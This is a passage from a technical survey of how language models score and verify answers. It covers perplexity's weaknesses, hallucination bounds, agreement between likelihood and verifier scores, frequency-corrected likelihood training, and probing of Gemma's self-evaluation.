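For any ε > 0, the log-perplexity of β's correct copy is therefore below −log(1 − γ) + ε once N is large enough. If the model copies α with complete certainty, this log-perplexity tends to zero as N grows.

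Suppose N is 1,000, and at every position the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to the bit it writes and 0.001 to the other. The correct copy of β then has a perplexity of 1.008, compared with 1.001 for the correct copy of α. Someone who saw only the perplexities would think the model had handled both strings almost perfectly.

Random sampling doesn't change much if the model is confident enough. The chance that the model makes any error when copying N bits of α is at most Nγ, which is 10% for 1,000 bits and γ = 0.0001. After reading β, the chance that it writes anything other than α is at most N(γ + ε), so if this is small, the model usually still miscopies β as α.

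Veličković and colleagues tested the result on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model, which they prompted to copy. In both tests, α was all zeros and β was all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the two prompts produced increasingly similar probabilities, the probability of a correct copy of β collapsed, and the two perplexities moved closer together. Gemma sometimes miscounted and predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early, which made the probabilities noisy, so the researchers drew trend lines through the data.

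Pasten and colleagues had found similar insensitivity when they asked several models to continue a string of 190 zeros. They tried 100 versions of the string, each with one zero changed at random, and no model's next token changed. Changing more zeros did affect some models. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, those in the middle had less, and those near the beginning had almost none.

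The theorem proves that such strings exist, but it doesn't show that they are common or how long they must be for a given model. It also depends on averaging over all the tokens. Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL, a variant of perplexity, may be less affected because it averages over far fewer tokens.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes LongPPL as keeping only tokens that a reference model predicts much better with the full text than with a short chunk of it. LongPPL also drops tokens that remain hard to predict with the full text, so it would probably drop the wrong digit from the opening example. When the average covered fewer than ten tokens, the estimates sometimes became extremely large.

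### Why the less accurate model can have lower perplexity

Perplexity can also favour the wrong model when each answer is a single token and there is nothing to dilute. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives the answer it chooses the same probability, c. The correct answer then has probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong. The log-perplexity, meaning the logarithm of the perplexity, is

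L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

Now take a second model with confidence c′. Setting its log-perplexity equal to L and solving for its accuracy gives

a′ = (L + log(1 − c′)) / (log(1 − c′) − log c′).

Plotting a′ against c′ gives a curve of equal perplexity. When confidence is above 1/2, models above the curve have lower perplexity than the first model, and models below it have higher perplexity.

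For example, a model with 80% accuracy and confidence 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.500. A second model with confidence 0.9 needs an accuracy of 82.0% to match it. With confidence 0.99 it needs 89.3%, and with 0.999 it needs 92.8%. A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore lose to the first one, either because it is too confident or because it is not confident enough:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
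| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 | 2.00 |

For a given accuracy, perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If the 90% model had confidence 0.9, its log-perplexity would be 0.325, well below the other model's. So in this setting, the less accurate model has the lower perplexity only when at least one model is miscalibrated.

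Miscalibration is more likely on unfamiliar inputs, so Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect there. They trained a Transformer to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy. On 128-bit strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

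### From choosing a model to scoring a solution

The paper by Veličković and colleagues is about choosing between models, where an evaluator has the correct answers and measures the probability each model assigns to them. Someone scoring a single solution doesn't have the correct answer and instead computes the likelihood of the text the solver wrote.

Averaging has the same effect on solution scores, since it is only arithmetic. The copying example shows a more serious problem, because the model's wrong copy contains no unlikely bit. With the numbers above, the wrong copy has probability 0.37 and the correct copy 0.00037, so any likelihood score, summed or averaged, ranks the wrong copy higher.

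The curves of equal perplexity don't apply to solution scoring. When an overconfident model is wrong, it gives the correct answer a very low probability, which raises the model's perplexity. But it gives the wrong answer it writes a very high probability. The model with confidence 0.999 gives a perplexity of 1.001 to every answer it chooses, including the 10% that are wrong. Overconfidence therefore worsens a model's score in model selection but improves its answers' scores in solution scoring. An evaluator who compared answers from different solvers, each scored under its own solver, would pick the answer from the most confident solver.

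### Likelihood as a test of validity

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability a model gives a whole statement to tell valid statements from errors. It shows that if these probabilities separate the two poorly, the model must also write many errors.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. Training texts come from a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. The test of validity uses a mixture of texts, half of them drawn from p and half drawn from E uniformly at random. The classifier calls a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. With err_iiv for the share of the mixture that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), the bound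 is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the texts above the threshold. If there are far more errors than valid texts and δ is small, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as the classifier misjudges a text. In that case, if the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, the model writes errors at least about 30% of the time.

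The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If valid texts lie below the threshold, the model must give the texts below the threshold the same total probability as p does, to within δ. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

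A birthday that never appeared in the training data shows how tight the bound can be. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong on the valid half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

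A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model puts all its probability on a text that p never produces in this example, so δ is 1. δ should generally be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities by one factor would reduce the training loss. Later training can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore doesn't show that a finished chat model has to make errors.

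When the analysis includes questions, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the threshold changes accordingly. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of training examples whose question is answered only once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

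Models also make errors about facts that are not rare. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models often invent references to publications, even though real references tend to appear many times online. They suggest that the models may represent such facts poorly.

A poor representation can cause errors, as in an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the last two words are "out of". The model must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, so no threshold on likelihood can separate the right ending from the wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only endings, the model is wrong at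 least half the time.

The bound works in only one direction, so a good classifier doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Suppose a question has one valid answer and a million wrong ones, and a model gives probability 0.5 each to the valid answer and one popular misconception. The threshold is one in a million, so the classifier accepts the valid answer and rejects all the wrong ones except the misconception. Half of the model's answers are false, but the classifier is almost never wrong on the mixture. The errors in the mixture are random, so on average only one text in two million is the misconception.

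## How closely likelihood and verification scores agree

A model can write an answer and then reject it. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to the question "what is 7+8?", but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and measures how often models contradict themselves this way.

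The simplest test is to ask a model a question and then ask it whether its own answer is correct. A model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score, so Li and colleagues added randomness. For arithmetic, they asked for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one. The model was consistent if it accepted an answer it had offered as correct or rejected one it had offered as wrong. For trivia, they showed the model its own correct and misleading answers to a question, in random order, and asked which was correct. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

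Averaged over five tasks, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time and GPT-4 75.8%. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was consistent 59.9% of the time over six tasks. Scores also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of trivia questions but only 62.0% of puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a given total. A failure doesn't show whether generation or verification went wrong, because a model that is asked for a wrong answer and gives a right one by mistake will fail the test even if it verifies answers correctly.

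The test covers only answers the model itself writes. If a solver nearly always names helium when asked for a noble gas, the test does not show whether its verifier would accept xenon. Evaluators often have to check answers from other models, including answers that the verifier's own model would hardly ever write. The verdict is also all-or-nothing, so a verifier that barely accepts an answer counts the same as one that is certain.

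### Correlation over many candidates

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues start from a fixed list of candidate answers, whether or not the model would write them. For each candidate, they compute the verifier score and the log-odds of the answer's first token after the question. Log-odds and log-probability are almost equal for unlikely tokens, so the log-odds are close to the likelihood score when the answer is a single unlikely token. They then correlate the verifier scores with the log-odds across all the candidates.

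The two scores can disagree in either direction. Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, answers Yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It answers No when asked whether olives are fruit, but "fruit" is its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of". Olives are fruit, at least botanically, so the likelihood is right in the second case and the verifier is wrong.

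These are the correlations for Gemma-2-2B before any extra training. The last two datasets contain only correct answers.

| Task | All candidates | Correct only | Incorrect only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the category of a thing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Substituting a word in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – |
| Trivia | – | 0.19 | – |

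The overall figures are higher because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers. Suppose half of the candidates are correct. Within each half, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at w, and the average correct answer scores d higher than the average incorrect one on both. Pooling the two halves adds d²/4 to the variance of each score and the same amount to their covariance, so

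overall correlation = (w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

With w = 0.5 and d = 2, the overall correlation is 0.75, close to the figure for categories. With w = 0.35 and d = 1.5, it is 0.58, the figure for word substitution. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated within each half, a gap of 2 would produce an overall correlation of 0.5. A good part of the 0.76 is therefore probably due only to both scores tracking correctness.

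Training can also improve a model's result on the binary test with little change in the correlation. Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on candidates whose likelihood and verification scores were both above or both below average. On word substitution, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55. On trivia, acceptance rose from 80.9% to 99.9%, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.20. This version of the binary test left out the randomness that Li and colleagues had added, so a model could do well on it just by learning to say Yes.

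Larger models show weak agreement too, at least on grammar. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They compared the sentences' probabilities and also asked the models for a judgement. Both methods were accurate, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25 between them. If two methods each pick the right sentence 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 82% of the pairs but have a kappa of zero.

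Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's judgements predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. They found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the two models were. The match was about as close with a copy trained from a different random starting point. The judgements carry information about grammar, but there is no sign that a model uses its own probabilities to produce them.

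### Why a correct answer can be unlikely

A weak correlation between likelihood and verification scores among correct answers doesn't necessarily mean that either score is faulty. A good verifier can give all of these answers nearly the maximum score, so its scores barely vary, while the solver has to split its probability among them.

A good verifier should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the name for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. But it would be strange for a solver to give the two answers equal probability, since people write "heart attack" far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues use this example in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) to illustrate the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues showed with "Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub".

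Answers with different meanings also share the total probability. If the task is to name a noble gas, there are seven correct answers, so even a solver that never makes a mistake can give them an average probability of at most 1/7. Helium will get much more than that and oganesson much less. Some researchers think all valid answers should get equal probability, while others think each answer's probability should match how often people write it.

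The effect can be large enough to change which answer scores highest. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" above "U.S. of A." They also compared two equally good explanations for why a bar had closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was some 55 times as likely. When they instead measured the log-probability of the bar closing given each explanation, it was about −12 for both. The model predicts the same words each time in this reversed version, so different wordings do not compete for probability.

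Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition between wordings cannot change a model's choice in a multiple-choice test if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top option has probability 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to other wordings of the runner-up, its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put the options and two solved examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices of models trained to follow instructions. Free-form solutions have no list of options to put in the prompt, so this remedy isn't available for them.

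Unusual style can also make good text unlikely. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested sentences where stress determines whether an answer fits the question, such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" as an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" The competing sentence put BOOK in capitals. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities identified the better answer more often than chance for all 17 models. But three larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the sentences. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising words without being prompted to, which makes the probabilities a less reliable measure of which sentence fits.

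Both sentences in a pair contain an emphasised word, so a fixed penalty for emphasis would cancel out. The explanation therefore works only if the penalty varies from word to word. Pasternak tested this explanation by replacing the capitals and italics with random symbols. Both methods became less accurate, but the accuracy of comparing probabilities fell proportionally more.

Some disagreements have causes other than competition and style. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could confirm it. The models learned to confirm facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the old facts sooner than the ability to confirm them.

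Davidson and colleagues then replaced each fact's answer with a new one and continued training. The models now wrote only the new, correct answer, but as verifiers they still wrongly accepted the old one too. The scores follow the same pattern as in the heart-attack case, with one likely answer, one unlikely answer and a verifier that accepts both, but here the unlikely answer is false.

### Deriving a corrected likelihood

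Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues ask how the two scores would be related for an idealised agent whose solver and verifier draw on the same beliefs. For a given question, v is one complete opinion about which answers are valid. One v might list the seven noble gases in all their spellings, and another might add hydrogen. The agent is unsure which opinion is right and gives each one a probability p(v).

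The verifier's probability that an answer y is valid is the total probability of the opinions that include it:

V(y) = the sum of p(v) over all v that include y.

To answer the question, the agent picks an opinion v with probability p(v), and then picks one of the answers on its list. Write π(y | v) for the chance of picking y from that list. The agent never gives an answer that v leaves out, so the solver's probability is

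G(y) = the sum of p(v) × π(y | v) over all v that include y.

Now suppose someone asks the same agent for a wrong answer. It picks an opinion in the same way, but then chooses among the answers that v leaves out, with probabilities π′(y | v):

G′(y) = the sum of p(v) × π′(y | v) over all v that leave out y.

Dividing G(y) by V(y) gives the average chance of picking y among the opinions that include it. Call this A(y). In the same way, G′(y) divided by 1 − V(y) is the average chance of picking y as a wrong answer among the opinions that leave it out. Call this B(y). So V(y) = G(y) / A(y) and 1 − V(y) = G′(y) / B(y), and dividing one by the other gives the theorem:

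V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = (G(y) / G′(y)) × r(y), where r(y) = B(y) / A(y).

The left side is the verifier's odds. Taking logarithms,

verifier score = log G(y) − log G′(y) + log r(y).

The only condition is that V(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent thinks an answer is valid with probability 0.8. If the answer is valid, the agent picks it 10% of the time when asked for a right answer. If it is invalid, the agent picks it 10% of the time when asked for a wrong one. Then G is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and G′ is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Their ratio is 4, which matches the verifier's odds of 0.8 to 0.2. If the agent picked it as a wrong answer only 5% of the time, G′ would be 0.01 and the ratio would be 8. But r would then be 0.5, and multiplying the ratio by r gives 4 again.

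Nobody can measure r in a real model, because that would require listing all the opinions and their probabilities. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues assume r is about 1. They reason that A and B both mostly reflect how common the answer is, and that this has little to do with whether it is correct. If so, log r is about zero, and the verifier score should equal log G(y) − log G′(y), which is their frequency-corrected score.

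The value of r doesn't need to be 1, as long as it is the same for every answer to a question. If it were 0.001 for all of them, the corrected scores would all be off by the same amount, and neither their order nor their correlation with the verifier score would change. In practice r could easily be far from 1, because a question usually has few valid answers and a vast number of invalid ones, so any one invalid answer may get a tiny share of the probability. The order and correlation can change if r differs between answers, for instance if some wrong answers are much more tempting than others that are equally common.

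Real models may not behave like the idealised agent. One can estimate V, G and G′ by prompting a model for a verdict, a right answer and a wrong answer, but the model may not have one stable set of beliefs behind all three. Developers put little effort into training models to give wrong answers, so G′ is probably the least reliable of the three.

### Three gases

Suppose a model gives these probabilities when asked to name a noble gas and when asked to name something that is not a noble gas. The numbers are invented.

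| Answer | Asked for a right answer | Asked for a wrong answer | Log-probability as a right answer | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helium | 0.6 | 0.0006 | −0.5 | 6.9 |
| Xenon | 0.02 | 0.00002 | −3.9 | 6.9 |
| Hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.3 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

Raw likelihood ranks hydrogen above xenon, although hydrogen is not a noble gas. Xenon is a rarer answer than helium by the same factor under both requests, so the correction cancels its rarity. Helium and xenon are each a thousand times more likely as right answers than as wrong ones, a log ratio of 6.9. Hydrogen is six times more likely as a wrong answer than as a right one. If r is 1, the verifier should accept helium and xenon with probability 0.999 each and hydrogen with probability 0.14.

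The corrected scores depend heavily on very small probabilities. If the model named xenon as a wrong answer 1% of the time because it misread the request, xenon's corrected score would drop from 6.9 to 0.7, which is still above hydrogen's score but far below helium's.

A correction that takes less compute, close to the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed, subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question. Suppose that without the question, the model gives helium a probability of 0.0003, xenon 0.00001 and hydrogen 0.0005. The corrected scores are 7.6, 7.6 and 4.6. The order is right, but hydrogen is closer to the other two than under the previous correction, because its overall frequency is less informative about this question than its popularity as a wrong answer.

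### What the correction does without training

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues tested both corrections on instructions from IFEval, Python problems from HumanEval and a task that asks for examples of a category. The candidates came from people's category lists and from various language models. The researchers computed every figure separately for each question before averaging, so differences in difficulty between questions can't inflate the results the way they can in a pooled comparison.

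| Task | Score | AUROC for correctness | Correlation with verifier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Raw likelihood | 0.575 | 0.163 |
| IFEval | Minus text without the question | 0.810 | 0.440 |
| IFEval | Minus wrong-answer request | 0.645 | 0.253 |
| HumanEval | Raw likelihood | 0.657 | 0.341 |
| HumanEval | Minus text without the question | 0.729 | 0.224 |
| HumanEval | Minus wrong-answer request | 0.711 | 0.385 |
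| Categories | Raw likelihood | 0.669 | 0.315 |
| Categories | Minus text without the question | 0.777 | 0.500 |
| Categories | Minus wrong-answer request | 0.812 | 0.480 |

Both corrections made likelihood a better guide to correctness on all three tasks. They also raised its correlation with the verifier score in five of the six cases. The exception was code scored with the correction that needs less compute, where the correlation fell even though the corrected likelihood separated right from wrong programs better than before.

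On IFEval, the correction that needs less compute did far better than the one the theorem suggests. Length may be part of the reason. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues note that some incorrect IFEval responses score highly partly because they are short, generic and close to the prompt. A long response has a low probability with or without the question, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the penalty for length. Another possible reason is that a request for a wrong response to "write an email with at least ten placeholders" is rather vague, so a model could respond to it in many ways.

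A correction can also throw away useful information. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues' correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easy part of ARC, it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 63.3%. They found that many correct answers there are stock phrases, which are likely text whatever the question, so how common an answer was helped indicate whether it was correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction also lowers the score of any answer that fits many questions. They found that it helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally hurt models that did better with the options listed.

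### Training the two scores to agree

RankAlign, also a training method, takes two question-and-answer pairs with clearly different likelihoods and trains the model to give Yes a higher probability for the more likely one. This raised Gemma-2-2B's overall correlation on categories from 0.76 to 0.94, and the correlations within the correct and incorrect groups to 0.88 and 0.89, but the verifier's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.970 to 0.935.

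This trade-off is questionable for an evaluator. The verifier now follows likelihood closely even among equally correct answers, so it adds less information to the likelihood score, which was already available. It will also tend to give lower scores to correct answers that are rarely written, such as xenon.

The training harmed the solver much more on word substitution. The overall correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and the verifier performed about as well as before, but the solver became far worse at ranking correct answers highly. Rodriguez and colleagues measure this ranking by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It fell from 0.179 to 0.0002, roughly what a model would get if it ranked every correct answer 5,000th. The training adjusted only the probability of Yes, but the solver and verifier share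 the same weights, and nothing in the training objective preserved the solver's rankings. The solver's ranking also deteriorated sharply in Llama-3.2-3B, but much less in the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

Correlation can also rise while the verdicts get worse, because it ignores the overall level of the scores. All the trivia answers in the test were correct. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's correlation from 0.13 to 0.70, but the share of answers it accepted fell from 100% to 5%. For the instruction-tuned version, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.65, while the share accepted fell from 64.3% to zero. A new threshold could correct some of these verdicts, but someone who looked only at the correlation would not know it was needed.

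FLORA, the training method in the 2026 paper, takes two answers to the same question and trains the model to give a higher corrected likelihood to the one its verifier prefers. It also trains on examples with known labels, and drops labelled pairs that would train the model wrongly, such as those where the verifier prefers an incorrect answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues chose tasks where the verifier was better than the solver, so that the solver could learn from it.

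The table gives results on new questions. The IFEval results are for the version of FLORA that subtracts the probability without the question, and the HumanEval results are for the version that uses the wrong-answer request. "Best rival" is the best result among three other training methods, including RankAlign.

| Task and model | AUROC: before | AUROC: best rival | AUROC: FLORA | Correlation: before | Correlation: best rival | Correlation: FLORA |
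| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

FLORA had the best AUROC in three of the four cases, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples did better in the fourth. The verifier did not get worse in any of them, and on code its accuracy rose by 11 to 17 percentage points. The correction seems to matter during training as well as scoring. Without it, the AUROC for Gemma-4-31B on code fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

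The IFEval test used only 20 prompts, so its results are tentative. On that test, the wrong-answer version of FLORA lowered Gemma-2-9B's AUROC from 0.78 before training to 0.61, so choosing the wrong correction can make the scores worse.

The code results have a bigger problem because the researchers changed the variable names to capitals in all the correct solutions, to include programs that are correct but unlikely. A model could then learn to recognise correct programs by their capitals, without checking whether they work. This may be why every training method, including plain fine-tuning, helped so much on code, and why the verifier improved too.

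All these gains are also gains in ranking a fixed set of candidates. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues did not show that the model's first answers became more accurate. A model can learn to rank xenon above hydrogen and still output "helium" every time, as before.

### Why two scores can agree and both be wrong

The theorem relates a model's two scores to its beliefs, so the scores can agree even when a belief is false. Suppose a model is 90% sure that hydrogen is a noble gas, which it isn't. The model names hydrogen with probability 0.45 when asked for a noble gas and with probability 0.05 when asked for something else. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, and the verifier's odds are also 9. The corrected likelihood and the verifier score are the natural logarithms of these values, so both are about 2.2.

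Training for agreement can make this worse, because a model can become more consistent by changing a correct score to match an incorrect one. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having Alpaca-30B answer questions and check its answers, then fine-tuning it only on the cases where the two matched, and repeating the process. They expected answers to be correct more often when the solver and verifier agreed, and on trivia questions accuracy was about 10 points higher when they did. Over three rounds, average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1% without any labelled data.

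Accuracy rose and then fell, while consistency kept rising. On the equation puzzles, the first round raised consistency from 71.2% to 82.4% and the share of correct solutions from 44.1% to 63.1%. By the third round, consistency had reached 97.0%, but only 47.5% of the solutions were correct. On plain arithmetic, the verifier's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 86.9% and then fell to 82.9%, while consistency rose to 96.5%.

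Filtering by agreement removes an error only if one of the two scores catches it. If a model writes a wrong answer and then accepts it, the answer and the judgement both stay in the training data, and the next round trains the model to repeat both mistakes. Li and colleagues found that solver and verifier improved together on tasks where they had different strengths. Where one was much stronger, the filtered data mostly reflected the stronger one, and only the weaker one improved.

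## What a model uses to check its own answer

Whether a model can catch its own errors depends on what it uses to check them. Research on human confidence provides two accounts, known as first-order and second-order. In the first-order account, the model checks an answer using the same signal that produced it, which for a language model means the token probabilities. In the second-order account, it evaluates the finished answer using a partly separate signal, which can indicate an error even when the first signal favoured the answer.

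Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" and then realise, on hearing it, that it is wrong.

They also argue that the first account rules out error detection under greedy decoding, because the model has already chosen the answer the signal favours, so rereading the signal should always support it. This goes a bit too far. When a question has many possible answers, the favoured one might have a probability of only 0.3, and a model could reject it for that reason without a second signal. But such a model would accept its likely answers and reject its unlikely ones, so we can still test the first account by checking whether likelihood predicts the verdict, even among wrong answers.

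### Checking trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Gemma answered with greedy decoding and without reasoning, usually in one to three tokens, and chose one of ten confidence phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N.

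Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers were therefore correct, a verifier gain of only 6 percentage points. Rejections were more informative, since about 84% of the rejected answers were wrong.

The next table gives AUROCs for how well two scores predicted acceptance. The likelihood is length-normalised, and the Qwen figures come from a replication with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 of the questions.

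| Model | Score | All answers | Wrong answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | Likelihood | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Likelihood | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Among wrong answers, likelihood predicted which ones the model would accept about as well as chance. In a second analysis in the same paper, Gemma's two figures for wrong answers are 0.53 and 0.70, which doesn't change the conclusion.

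Likelihood's success over all of Gemma's answers probably comes from correctness. Likelihood predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.76, and Gemma mostly rejected wrong answers. Suppose likelihood has no other connection with the verdict. If one picks an accepted and a rejected answer at random, there are four kinds of pair:

| Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs | Chance that the accepted one is likelier |
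| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Wrong | 68% | 0.76 |
| Correct | Correct | 13% | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15% | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Correct | 3% | 0.24 |

The weighted average is 0.67, which matches the AUROC that Kumaran and colleagues observed. For stated confidence, which predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, the same calculation gives 0.66, but they observed 0.80. Correctness therefore doesn't fully explain the connection between stated confidence and the verdict.

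Stated confidence and likelihood predicted correctness about equally well. The Y or N verdict alone did worse than either, with an AUROC of 0.65.

One weakness of the test is that it uses the likelihood of a single string, which can be low because the same answer can be worded in other ways. The model's verdict might instead follow the total likelihood of all those wordings, which would still be a first-order signal. Sampling many answers and counting how often they agree with the first one would test the first account more fairly.

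### The token after the answer

The evidence from inside the model depends less on that one measure. A model processing a text computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token in every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers.

Gemma apparently computed most of its verdict on an answer before processing the request to verify it. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the line break directly after the answer. Because the model processes text from left to right, these activations can't reflect the request, which comes later. At layer 30 of 62, the probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.99 over all answers and 0.96 among wrong ones (0.89 in another analysis). The best combination of the other scores reached 0.91 and 0.72. The probe's output correlated strongly with the verifier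 score (0.91), but among wrong answers it barely correlated with likelihood (0.02).

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They measured error detection by d′, which compares how often the model accepts correct and wrong answers:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

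On 1,000 questions, Gemma's d′ was 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers lowered it to 0.09. The researchers then used activation patching, restoring the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict there too.

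Removing the information only at the line break had no effect. Removing it at the last token of the answer did serious damage in the earlier layers, and in some middle layers removing it at both positions was worse than removing it at the answer token alone. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the same signal, so the line break is only one of the places where the model keeps its evaluation.

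Patching doesn't show whether the line break carries an evaluation or just a copy of the answer, which later layers could evaluate. Some evidence comes from an earlier study of stated confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, in which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) swapped the activations at the line break between questions. When Gemma had been confident about one question and unsure about the other, its stated confidence moved towards the level it had given for the question the activations came from. Swaps between questions on which Gemma was equally confident had no such effect.

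The same study also intervened at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token. If the model based its stated confidence on those probabilities, the intervention should have changed that confidence, but it didn't. Six measures based on likelihood together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

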